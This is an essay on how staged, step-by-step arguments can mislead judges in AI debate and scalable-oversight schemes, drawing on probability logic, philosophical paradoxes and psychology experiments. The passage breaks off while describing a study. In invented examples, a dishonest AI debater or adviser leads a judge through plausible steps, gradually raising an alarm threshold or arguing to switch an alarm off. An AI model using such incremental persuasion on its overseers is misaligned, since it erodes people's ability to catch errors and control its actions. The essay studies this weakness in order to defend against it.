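# Staged arguments as a weakness of AI debate and AI-assisted oversight

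## What a staged argument is, and why AI oversight relies on judging steps

In a staged argument, someone presents a series of small steps and asks a judge to accept each one before drawing the conclusion. Teachers and lawyers often argue this way, and usually nobody objects. It matters to AI safety researchers because several of their proposals for supervising very capable AI systems have a person judge individual steps. The worry is that a judge who accepts every step may reach a conclusion they would have rejected if asked about it directly.

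This worry appears in Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates argues by question and answer that philosophers should rule the city. Adeimantus, one of the listeners, interrupts (487b–c). He admits that nobody can refute Socrates, but says that people who hear Socrates argue suspect a trick. Because they have little practice at this kind of argument, they think each question leads them slightly astray, and the small errors add up until they contradict what they said at the start. Adeimantus compares them to weak draughts players whom an expert gradually shuts in until they have no move left. They have nothing to say, he adds, "yet the truth is not affected by that outcome."

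Adeimantus also points to actual philosophers as evidence. He says that most of those who stay with the subject become cranks, and that even the best are useless to their cities. Socrates agrees but keeps his conclusion. He describes a ship whose sailors fight over the helm and call the one real navigator a useless stargazer, and he argues that philosophers are useless only because cities don't know how to use them. Whether or not one accepts the parable, the exchange shows the whole difficulty, which is that listeners can't infer that the conclusion is true from their failure to answer the steps, or that a step is false from their dislike of the conclusion.

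### Why overseers judge steps

Scalable oversight, which some researchers call amplified oversight, is a set of methods for a weaker overseer to supervise AI systems whose work it cannot fully check unaided. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training produces models that merely sound truthful. A common remedy is to let AI systems do the searching and leave the person something small to judge. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), gives the example of a legal contract. A second AI flags a few lines as flawed, and the person judges those lines instead of searching the full text.

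*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known method of this kind. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge (a person, or in many experiments a weaker model) decides which system wins and which loses. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Experimenters often assign the roles in advance, with an honest debater defending the correct answer and a dishonest debater defending a wrong one.

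"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, the judge picks Bob's proposal based on passport processing, without comparing the two places in full. The debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments. That path is evidence about the whole tree only if a capable opponent would have steered the debate to a weaker point in the argument if there were one.

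The same trick shortens long chains of reasoning. In an argument of 1,024 steps, the proponent states what holds after step 512, the opponent says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After ten halvings, the judge has one step to check. Irving and colleagues apply this to counting the primes up to some huge number. The judge does a little addition and subtraction and then tests one number for primality. In theory, the gain from judging steps is large, at least if the debaters play perfectly. With a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work (an amount that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length), debate can then answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks one answer and its supporting evidence reaches only NP, a class within PSPACE that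 most complexity theorists think is much smaller.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, mostly over short but confusing physics problems. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater dodged questions and drew attention away from the weak parts of the case. The researchers therefore turned to recursive debate, which splits a claim into subclaims (smaller claims that support it) and repeats this on a disputed subclaim until it reaches one the judge can decide. Under their rules, each side supported its position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then objected to the other side's claims. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection became the topic of the next round. The winner of the last round won the entire debate. The researchers wanted judges to be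 right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

The question that settles a debate can be very different from the original one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a software example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces through the function, the reviewer disputes one call to a library, the coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. A person can then settle the debate by looking up the version number, having read almost none of the code.

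In consultancy, the one-sided counterpart of debate, a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate. Their judges had to answer questions about a story they could not read, with help from one expert who had read it. The experimenters told the expert to defend the wrong answer half of the time, and the judge decided when to stop. Consultancy was meant as a worst case, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that an ordinary person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position. Socrates' listeners were in that position too. Nobody on the judge's side has the expertise to pick out the weak step, and the consultant largely decides what the steps are.

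Some training methods also judge steps without any argument between models. Process reward models, which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists beside debate, score each intermediate step of a model's reasoning. The evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and coding, where one can often check a step on its own.

There is a decent case for judging an argument step by step. A small check is easier than a large one, and Zhang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a series of local checks keeps both kinds of error (accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one) within set limits, while a single check of the whole with the same total effort does not. These conditions are demanding, because each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim however the model answers. For example, if a conference schedule must meet $J$ requirements and contains a conflict, checking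 one requirement at random catches the conflict with probability at least $1/J$. In a staged argument the arguer usually chooses the steps, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Irving and colleagues saw some of the danger when they proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. They imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can keep only three in view at a time, so the judge can check each step but can't grasp the whole argument. They also describe a simulation with random noise, in which a dishonest debater picks the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. They call it an empirical question whether people judge well enough for debate to work.

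### The stepwise verdict and the outright verdict

To ask that question precisely, we need two verdicts from a judge on the same conclusion. The judge gives the stepwise verdict after going through the steps and the outright verdict after hearing the conclusion without them. If the verdicts differ, the meaning of the difference depends on whether the conclusion is true.

| | The conclusion is true | The conclusion is false |
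|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts by steps, would reject outright** | The judge learned something from the steps | The steps misled the judge |
| **Judge rejects by steps, would accept outright** | The steps cost the judge a correct belief | The judge discovered a mistake |

One of the OpenAI physics questions can fill both cells of the top row. An ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in a glass of water. Does the water level change when the ice melts? A judge who pictures the bubble may well reject the correct answer, "it stays the same", when judging it outright, but accept it after going through the steps. Floating ice pushes aside water equal to its own weight. Melting doesn't change that weight, and the air in the bubble weighs next to nothing. So the meltwater fills the space that the ice took up below the surface, and the level stays the same.

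A dishonest debater could also argue in steps. They could say that ice shrinks when it melts, that the bubble's volume vanishes too, that the cube therefore takes up less room afterwards, and so the water level must fall. Every step before the last is true, but the conclusion is false because part of the cube was above the water to begin with. Barnes and colleagues often saw the dishonest side break the problem down in the wrong way and then make claims that were individually true.

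Learning from a staged argument and being misled by one can feel the same to a judge. In both cases, the judge starts out doubtful, finds nothing wrong with any step and changes their mind. A difference between the judge's outright verdict and their verdict after judging the steps therefore doesn't prove an error, and the outright verdict isn't a reliable standard either. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and *AI safety via debate* lists this among the reasons debate might fail. A judge who always went back to the outright verdict couldn't be misled by staged arguments, but couldn't learn from them either.

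### How one would measure the problem

The comparison that would measure the problem is simple to describe. Take conclusions whose truth the experimenters know, some true and some false. Show each conclusion to some judges by steps and to others outright. The two groups should be different people, since nobody can forget the steps after seeing them, and a judge who has already given an outright verdict may want to stick to it. Then compare how often each group accepts:

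$$\text{gain} = S_{\text{true}} - O_{\text{true}}, \qquad \text{harm} = S_{\text{false}} - O_{\text{false}}$$

Here $S$ is the share of conclusions that judges accept by steps and $O$ the share they accept outright.

The experiment needs both true and false conclusions. Suppose judges accept 50% of the true conclusions and 20% of the false ones when they are presented outright, but 80% and 50% when they are argued in steps. Testing only true conclusions would show a 30-point gain in accuracy, and testing only false ones would show a 30-point loss. With equal numbers of each, the judges are right 65% of the time either way, so the steps make them more likely to accept a conclusion but no better at telling true from false.

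It would also help to have a third group of judges read the same material in one piece, with the conclusion stated first. Steps usually add new facts, and without this group one can't separate the effect of those facts from the effect of the staging.

Existing experiments contain parts of this design. Barnes and colleagues planned to compare judges' answers after a debate with their answers before seeing anything and after a single explanation, but moved on to quicker ways of testing their rules. Michael and colleagues recorded each judge's probabilities before the arguments and again at every round. However, their judges hadn't read the story, and in 91% of debates they began between 45% and 55%. A judge who starts that close to even hasn't rejected either answer outright, so there is no rejection for the steps to overturn. This limitation matters for the wider literature because, according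 to the review of the evidence in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), debate has helped mainly where the debaters know something the judge does not.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer. Its judges were models that saw a full coding or logic problem and a stronger model's proposed answer. Some runs gave the judge only the answer, some added the stronger model's defence of it (consultancy), and some also added a critic (debate). The one-sided defence made judges more likely to agree with the answer whether it was right or wrong, much as in the invented figures above. Compared with consultancy, debate cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference overall in the other two. These judges read complete speeches and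 ruled once at the end, so the result concerns advocacy in general and doesn't show what happens when a judge has to accept twenty separate steps before the conclusion.

### The cooling alarm

In an invented example, an engineer at a chemical plant works with an AI adviser. The adviser says that the alarm on the cooling line went off nine times last month, and that the temperature did not pass the safe limit on any of those nights. It adds that a second sensor covers the same pipe and that the night crew has begun to ignore the alarm. The engineer accepts each of 20 such steps, and then accepts the adviser's conclusion that the alarm can be switched off. The engineer would have refused if the adviser had opened with this proposal.

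It is not yet clear who is right. The alarm may be redundant, in which case the refusal would have been mere habit, or it may guard against a failure that none of the 20 steps mentions. A needless alarm would disturb some sleep, but a missing one could lead to the loss of the plant. So a method that left the engineer's overall accuracy unchanged could still be a bad one here if it led to fewer wrong refusals but more wrong acceptances.

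If the steps did mislead the engineer, they could have done so in at least four ways. The small doubts about each step may have added up. The engineer may have compared each step with the one before it and lost track of the starting point. Agreeing to the early steps may have made the later ones harder to refuse, as in the foot-in-the-door effect, where people become more willing to grant a large request after granting a small one. Or the argument may contain a false step that neither the engineer nor the adviser can find, as in the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes.

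## How small doubts add up over many steps

Suppose the engineer at the chemical plant is 97% sure of each of the adviser's 20 steps. If the steps are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of another, the chance that all 20 hold is 0.97 to the 20th power, or about 54%. The engineer can therefore agree with each step and still be only slightly more than 50% confident in the whole argument.

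Twenty claims about one cooling line probably aren't independent, so it would be good to have a figure that holds regardless. Call the probability that a step is false the doubt about it, here 3%. The argument contains a false step if step 1 is false, or step 2 is false, and so on. Adding up the 20 doubts counts every such case at least once, and counts a case twice if two steps fail together. So the chance of at least one false step can't exceed the sum of the doubts:

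$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps hold}) \;\ge\; 1 - (d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n)$$

Here $d_i$ is the doubt about step $i$. For the alarm, this gives a floor of 1 − 20 × 0.03, or 40%. If the argument is valid (the conclusion must be true whenever all the steps are), the conclusion is at least as probable as all the steps being true together, so the same floor applies to it. Ernest Adams built a probability logic on this result to study how uncertain the conclusion of a valid argument can be, given the uncertainty of its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with the first proof, in 1966.

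| Steps at 97% each | Chance that all hold, if independent | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 85% |
| 10 | 74% | 70% |
| 20 | 54% | 40% |
| 33 | 37% | 1% |
| 34 | 36% | none |

Adams and Levine (1975) show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that the floor can't be raised in general. If an argument needs all of its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This happens when each step fails in a different 3% of cases. If all the steps fail in the same 3% of cases, the chance that they all hold is 97%. So an engineer who knows nothing about how the steps are related can only say that this chance is between 40% and 97%. With two steps, the range would have been 94% to 97%. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, call this widening "degradation" and study it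 in several common forms of argument.

With 34 or more steps, the doubts add up to more than 100%, so there is no guarantee at all. To be 95% sure of a whole argument, however its steps are related, someone must keep the total doubt to 5%. That allows 0.25% per step for 20 steps. For the 1,024-step argument that Irving and colleagues use to illustrate debate, it allows about one chance in 20,000 of error per step, far less than people normally allow when they accept a claim.

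Real arguments often do better than this because they contain redundancy. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, since all 1,000 answers would have to be right. "At least 600 are Democrats" is much safer, because it holds even if up to 29 of the 629 reports are false. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average number of false reports among the 629 is 6.29, so the chance of 30 or more is at most 21%. The looser conclusion is therefore at least 79% probable even if the errors come in clusters, while the exact one has no guaranteed minimum probability.

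The same could be true of the alarm. If the 20 steps formed ten pairs, and the argument needed only one step of each pair, the lowest possible chance of success would rise from 40% to 70%. If the steps were also independent, the chance would be about 99%. The chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether the argument needs every one of the adviser's steps or whether some of them separately support the same point, and a judge who sees only one step at a time may not be able to tell.

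### A sound argument and a true conclusion

There is a way to get an exact figure without assuming independence. For each step, the engineer can ask how likely it is *given that all the earlier steps hold*, and then multiply:

$$P(S_1 \wedge \dots \wedge S_n) = P(S_1)\times P(S_2 \mid S_1)\times \dots \times P(S_n \mid S_1 \wedge \dots \wedge S_{n-1})$$

This follows from the definition of conditional probability. If the engineer is 97% sure of each step given that the earlier ones hold, then the chance that all the steps hold is 54%, however the steps are related. In the earlier worst case, where the failures never coincide, the conditional figures would fall from 97% at the first step to 93% at the last. The judge of a staged argument is asked for something close to these conditional figures anyway, since they consider each new step with the earlier ones already granted. But the judge usually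 answers "yes" and not "97%", so nobody has the numbers to multiply.

The product is the chance that the argument is sound, meaning that it is valid and all its steps are true. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The adviser might be wrong about the second sensor while the alarm is redundant for some other reason. The full calculation is

$$P(C) = P(C \mid \text{all hold})\,P(\text{all hold}) + P(C \mid \text{some step fails})\,P(\text{some step fails})$$

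If the argument is valid, the first term is 54%. If the engineer thinks the alarm would still have an even chance of being redundant if some step were false, the total is about 77%. With less charitable assumptions, it could be as low as 54%. Suppes gives the general rule in *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence*. If $B$ has probability $p$, and $A$ has probability $r$ given $B$, it follows only that $A$ has a probability of *at least* $r \times p$. The gap between this minimum and the actual probability depends on how plausible the conclusion is apart from the argument.

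A low product doesn't refute the conclusion. An engineer who works out 54% has learned that the argument alone doesn't justify much confidence, and should still ask what else bears on the alarm. Even at 77%, a careful engineer would leave the alarm on, because being wrong could mean losing the plant.

### Believing every step and doubting the whole

Two paradoxes in philosophy describe this situation. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) notes that academic authors often thank their colleagues in the preface and take responsibility for any remaining errors. Some even say that the book certainly contains errors. Such an author believes each statement in the book but, having received corrections to earlier books, also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable, and we would think less of an author who claimed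 that the book was flawless.

The alarm argument would reach this point at 23 steps. If each step independently has a 97% chance of being true, it is more likely than not that at least one is false. An engineer could therefore accept every step and still reasonably say that at least one is probably wrong. Adeimantus made much the same complaint on behalf of Socrates' listeners, who had good grounds for thinking there was a bad step even though they couldn't name it. Barnes and Christiano's argument trees put debaters in this position too.

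The lottery paradox, from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, is a more extreme case. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If that is enough to accept that ticket 1 will lose, it is enough for every other ticket too. Together, these accepted claims imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. The 1,000 doubts of 0.1% each add up to 100%, so the guaranteed minimum probability that all the claims are true is zero, which is also the actual probability.

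Makinson's own tentative answer is that the author is rational in holding each belief but not in holding all of them together. He admits an unwelcome consequence, which is that an author who wants a rational set of beliefs has to change some of them. Almost fifty years later, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) blames the rule of conjunction, which allows anyone who has accepted $A$ and accepted $B$ to accept "$A$ and $B$". He argues that the rule is unreliable under uncertainty, but that we can still use it as a "lossy" rule if we remember that something is lost each time.

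Pollock, in *Justification and Defeat*, wants a theory that treats the lottery and preface paradoxes differently, with good reason. If you learn that 999 tickets have lost, you know that the last one has won. If you learn that all the other statements in a book are true, you have no reason to think worse of the remaining one, and perhaps some reason to think better of it. The probability that a ticket loses, given that all the earlier ones lost, therefore falls to zero by the last ticket, while the probability that a statement is true, given that all the earlier ones are true, stays level or rises. Most staged arguments are presumably more like the book.

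Another option is to give up all-or-nothing acceptance. The engineer then has 97% confidence in each step and 54% confidence in all of them together, which leaves nothing to explain. This answer seems too easy to me only where a protocol demands a plain "accept" or "reject" for each step, because people may then assume, without noticing, that accepting each step means accepting all of them together.

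None of these answers requires the engineer to switch off the alarm. Makinson's 1965 answer comes closest, because it implies that someone who accepts every step of a valid argument and believes the conclusion is false has contradictory beliefs. But that person can remove the contradiction by becoming less sure of the steps, and someone who merely withholds judgement on the conclusion hasn't contradicted anything.

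### What people do with a chain of doubts

The evidence suggests that people mostly don't keep track of how small doubts add up, though a judge who did could assess a staged argument correctly. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between pairs of bets, which Tversky and Kahneman describe in their 1974 review, *Judgment under Uncertainty*. In one pair, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although that bet wins 48% of the time and the single draw wins 50%. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is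 that people start from the probability of one draw and don't adjust it far enough.

These are differences of two percentage points, so nobody lost much by choosing badly. The direction of the error matters more, because a judge who starts from 97% and adjusts too little will be too confident in a 20-step argument. Explaining the mathematics may not help much. In *Verbal and Behavioral Learning in a Probability Compounding Task* (2003), people chose between simple and compound lotteries after some practice, and some received more information than others about how probabilities combine. The information affected what they said but not which lotteries they chose.

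Bar-Hillel's bettors knew the odds of every draw, but a judge in a staged argument usually has to form a view of one step and then use it in the next. Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973) studied chains of this kind in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* and found that people often carry their best guess forward as if it were certain. If the engineer does this for 20 steps, only the doubt about the last one is left, and the engineer feels 97% sure when the right figure is 54%.

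*Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) tested this with stories such as one about a lake that has lost both its sculpin fish and its crayfish. Juga snails could explain both losses, or two other kinds of snail could explain one each. The main analysis covered 72 people who thought the single cause was at least as likely as the pair in every story. On average, they gave the single cause a 66% chance and the pair 34%. They then estimated the chance that the lake also had a growth of bacteria.

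The average estimate was 60% when both explanations "occasionally" led to bacteria, and it rose to 71% when the juga snails "usually" did. When the pair of snails "usually" did, the average was 59%. People had just put the chance that the pair was responsible at one in three, but they reasoned as if that chance were zero. If they had weighed both explanations by their own odds, their estimate should have risen by about five points.

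A further version stated the odds of the two causes, at 65% and 35%, and people again ignored the less likely one. That is weaker evidence, because in this version even the more likely cause moved the estimates by only five points. The last version is the most useful for oversight. It also put a number beside each vague word (about 20% of the time for "occasionally", about 80% for "usually"), and the less likely cause then raised the average estimate from 34% to 48%, a rise of 14 points where the correct calculation gives 21. So people can do roughly the right calculation, but only when they have all the figures in front of them. This suggests a simple precaution for staged arguments, which is to have the judge give a number for every step and to display the running product.

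The same researchers later found the pattern in eight studies, reported in *Belief digitization* (2020). *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty* (Dewitt, Li and colleagues, 2021) studied it differently, with 225 people. Participants saw the record of two early-warning tests for cancer. One had been right six of the seven times it reported cancer, and the other had been right four of the seven times it gave the all-clear. For a new patient, the first test reported cancer and the second gave the all-clear. Participants said how their view of each test's accuracy had changed, before anyone knew whether the patient was ill.

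According to the researchers' model, both estimates should fall a little, because each test now has a report against it that may well be right. Only six people lowered both. A third of the participants raised their estimate of the better test and lowered the other, as if they knew that the better test was right this time. Another third changed neither estimate, which is understandable because the correct changes are only a few points.

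The people who raised the better test's score made the more worrying mistake. Someone who assumes a source was right, and then counts this as evidence that the source is reliable, will trust it more each time, whether or not it is reliable. An engineer could come to trust the adviser this way over 20 steps without checking any of them.

These experiments used two-stage chains with probabilities nearer 70% than 97%, and nobody was arguing for a conclusion. They show that people drop doubts along the way, but not how much doubt people would drop over 20 steps. All the participants were human, and language models that serve as judges may not do better merely because they can multiply. It would be easy to test them on the snail problem, with and without the percentages.

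### Splitting a true claim until it looks false

Breaking an event into stages and multiplying their probabilities can also make the event look less likely than it is. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the case to illustrate this mistake, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

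He describes three ways to go wrong. First, people multiply the plain probabilities of the stages when they should use conditional ones, and even those who know this find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages went well. Second, they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid extreme figures, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable. In the alarm example, if the engineer is 99.5% confident in each step but says 97% because it feels more modest, the product falls from 90% to 54%.

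Silver's forecast is an imperfect example, because a low figure in 2015 may have been reasonable. A later wiki article, *Multiple stage fallacy*, makes the narrower charge that he was wrong about the last two stages given success in the first four. Even that is hard to establish from market prices, which by March reflected much more information than Trump's success in four stages.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied many probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his figures were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes to success because he thought them much less likely. A commenter on Yudkowsky's side answered that conditioning properly on some 30 events is very hard. Kaufman's estimates gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well.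 If they did, it would probably be because cryonics had become big and successful, which would also reduce most of the later risks. Other readers objected to the word "fallacy", and one recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting tournament routinely used such estimates. The objection seems right, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct and the errors lie in the numbers people put in.

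van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, connects Yudkowsky's point with people's failure to multiply along a chain. If success at one stage usually makes the next more likely, then people who don't multiply the plain figures may be following a habit that serves them well outside the laboratory. Marbles drawn with replacement are unusual in that the earlier draws have no bearing on the later ones.

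Philosophers of religion had a similar dispute. Alvin Plantinga objected that Richard Swinburne's historical case for Christian doctrine has to establish God's existence first and then add further claims, so that the probability dwindles with each addition. As Biola University's *Problem of dwindling probabilities* recounts, Timothy McGrew replied that the later claims bring new evidence. On a fixed body of evidence, "$A$ and $B$" can never be more probable than $A$, but new evidence can make "$A$ and $B$" more probable than $A$ was before. Plantinga accepted this and said he was objecting to the way Swinburne had first put the argument. Likewise, in the alarm example, if the adviser produces a maintenance log at step 12 that confirms steps 3 to 11, the engineer should raise the probabilities of those steps before multiplying.

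A fair split includes only the steps that the conclusion needs. The adviser's remark that the night crew has begun to ignore the alarm may be true and useful, but the alarm could be redundant even if the crew still responded to it, so the 3% doubt about that remark shouldn't lower the probability of the conclusion. If only eight of the 20 steps are needed, the chance that all eight hold, at 97% each, is 78%. Each step's probability should also be conditional on the earlier steps, take in all the evidence, and be as close to 100% as that evidence warrants. An engineer who has read the alarm log should be much more than 97% sure that the alarm went off nine times.

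Lists of things that could go wrong need the same care. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error. A critic who wants to keep the alarm could name 20 independent ways removing it might end in disaster, give each a modest-sounding 3% chance, and arrive at a 46% chance of disaster.

The engineer can check these estimates by also judging the 20 steps as five blocks of four. If 97% per step is right, each block should get about 89%. If the engineer gives each block 97% as well, the total comes to 86% instead of 54%, only because the steps were grouped differently. The test doesn't show which figure is right, since the block estimates will be too high if the engineer overrates conjunctions, and the single-step estimates will be too low if the engineer avoids extreme figures.

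## Judging each step by comparison with the last

Doubts add up over a long argument even if the judge holds every step to the same standard. A different problem arises when the standard moves. Suppose the AI adviser at the chemical plant proposes raising the temperature that triggers the alarm from 60°C to 61°C, instead of switching the alarm off. It argues that one degree makes no practical difference, and the engineer agrees. A month later it proposes 62°C for the same reason. After 20 such proposals, the alarm goes off at 80°C, a setting the engineer would have refused on the first day.

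This engineer compares each setting with the one before it. If the engineer tolerates any change up to $t$, then $n$ changes can move the setting by $n \times t$, and there is no limit on $n$. An engineer who instead compares every setting with the original 60°C, and tolerates a total change of up to $T$, stays within $T$ of it.

Most people are presumably somewhere in between. One simple way to model this is to say that the judge has a benchmark, which moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards each new item. If the items rise by $s$ each time, the gap between the new item and the benchmark grows by $s$ per round and also shrinks by the fraction $a$ of itself. It levels off when the two cancel out:

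$$\text{gap} = \frac{s}{a}$$

Suppose the engineer objects to anything more than three degrees above the benchmark. If the benchmark moves halfway to each new proposal, the gap levels off at two degrees and the engineer never objects. If it moves a quarter of the way, the gap would level off at four degrees, so the engineer objects to the fifth proposal, at 65°C. But the adviser chooses the step size. With half-degree steps, the gap levels off at two degrees even for this slower benchmark, and the adviser can move the alarm setting as high as they like. So in this model, only a fixed benchmark is safe.

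Not every staged argument works this way. The 20 factual steps about the cooling line in the earlier version of the example weren't a graded series, and the engineer could judge each one separately. The problem arises when the judge faces the same question again and again about slightly different things, such as whether an AI agent's latest action is still within its instructions. (Something similar happens when a word changes its meaning a little between the steps of a debate.)

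Gradual change can also be reasonable. If each month's log showed that the line ran safely at the new setting, the engineer would have good grounds for going a degree further. The mistake is to treat last month's approval as evidence that the line ran safely.

### The heap and the forced march

Philosophers have discussed this pattern since antiquity as the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for heap. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap. Taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so 9,999 grains also make a heap, and so do 9,998. Repeating this step 9,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Each step looks true and the logic is very simple, but the conclusion is false.

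Philosophers disagree about the solution. Some think that "heap" has an exact boundary which nobody can find, so one of the 9,999 steps is false. Others think that the word has many acceptable boundaries, each of which makes a different step false. A third group thinks that each step falls very slightly short of being true, and that these shortfalls add up. On all three views, a sensible person rejects the conclusion without being able to point to the bad step.

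That is easy enough for someone who reads the argument on paper, but harder in the version that the philosopher Terence Horgan called the forced march, where a questioner shows the piles one at a time and the person has to give a verdict on each. The person starts by saying "heap". If they never change their answer, they end up calling one grain a heap. If they change it at some pile, they have treated that pile differently from the one before, which looks exactly the same. Allowing the answer "unclear" doesn't help much, because there must then be a first pile that they call unclear.

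A judge who has to accept or reject each step of a staged argument is also on a forced march. Conscientious judges may be the most vulnerable, because they feel that every refusal needs a reason. "You accepted 61 degrees," the adviser can say, "so what is wrong with 62?" The engineer has no good answer about 62 in particular, but should reply that the line has to go somewhere and that any exact place for it will be a bit arbitrary. Speed limits are useful even though they are arbitrary in the same way.

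### A chain that philosophers still argue about

Nobody thinks that one grain is a heap, but some serious people accept the conclusions of certain chains of small steps in ethics. Philosophers call these chains spectrum arguments, and Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels developed well-known examples about pain.

This example uses invented numbers. A year of torture is terrible, but two years of pain that is 10% less intense seem worse. Four years of pain that is 10% less intense again seem worse still. After 44 such steps, the pain is about 1% as intense as it was at the start, which might be a mild ache, and lasts about 18 trillion years. If each stage is worse than the one before, the ache is worse than the year of torture. Many people find this unbelievable and say that no amount of mild aching could be as bad as a year of torture.

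One can accept the conclusion. If the badness of a pain is its intensity times its duration, each step makes things 80% worse and the argument is good. People who reject the conclusion usually have to reject a step as well, which means that somewhere along the chain, doubling the duration doesn't make up for a 10% drop in intensity. That is uncomfortable because no step looks weaker than its neighbours. Temkin and Rachels raised the more radical possibility that "worse than" isn't transitive, meaning that A can be worse than B, and B worse than C, without A being worse than C. In that case, every step could be right and the conclusion could still be wrong.

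I think the most useful question to ask about any chain of comparisons is whether the relation is transitive. "Too similar to matter" obviously isn't. 61 degrees is too similar to 60 to matter, and 62 to 61, but nobody would infer that 80 is too similar to 60, so the adviser's chain proves nothing about the final setting. "Worse than" is transitive on most accounts, so someone who accepts all 44 comparisons of pain has strong reason to either accept the conclusion or change one of their verdicts. Here the outright verdict might well be the mistaken one, because people are not good at imagining 18 trillion years.

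### People sorting colours in order

The forced march is easy to run as an experiment, and the results don't fit the idea that small steps can lead a judge along indefinitely. Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and order effects in color categorization*, showed people coloured squares from the borderline between green and blue, and between yellow and orange. They were looking for hysteresis, which here would mean that people who see the colours in order keep using the first category for longer. For example, someone who starts at green would still say "green" well into the borderline shades.

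They found the reverse. People who saw the squares in order tended to switch early, so they were more likely to call a borderline shade "blue" when coming from green than when coming from blue. This happened both when people chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no about a single name. It didn't happen when they matched colours instead of naming them, which suggests that the order affected how people used the words, not how the squares looked.

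The researchers' explanation starts from the idea that people can use a word strictly or tolerantly. A borderline shade counts as both green and blue when the words are used tolerantly, and as neither when they are used strictly. People therefore have some choice of name, and in an ordered series they seem to use that choice to mark the change. *Tolerance effect in categorisation with vague predicates* (2013) reports findings consistent with this. People in that experiment categorised a series of tomatoes that ran from red to orange, and the findings suggest that tolerance of small differences had a negative effect on categorisation.

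If overseers behaved like this, small steps would make them stop the adviser sooner, but I wouldn't rely on it. People have used colour words since early childhood, so they bring a fixed standard and can see at a glance that a square is no longer properly green. They have no such familiar standard for how much an AI agent may do without asking. Also, nobody in these experiments was trying to get a particular answer out of the participants. Still, the results show that we can't assume that people drift when they judge a graded series.

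### Approving estimates of money in a jar

The laboratory study closest to an overseer's job is Gino and Bazerman (2009), *When misconduct goes unnoticed*. Bazerman has since withdrawn his support for it after a failed replication, so the numbers below are not reliable evidence. The design would still make a good test with AI outputs in place of the jars used in the study.

In Study 1, 76 people, most of them students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies. In one part of the study, they acted as approvers for 16 rounds, each showing a jar that held about $10 and an estimate of its contents. To approve the estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. For half of them, the estimates stayed at about $10 for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in round 11. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round, also reaching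 $14 in round 11. From then on, both groups saw identical estimates.

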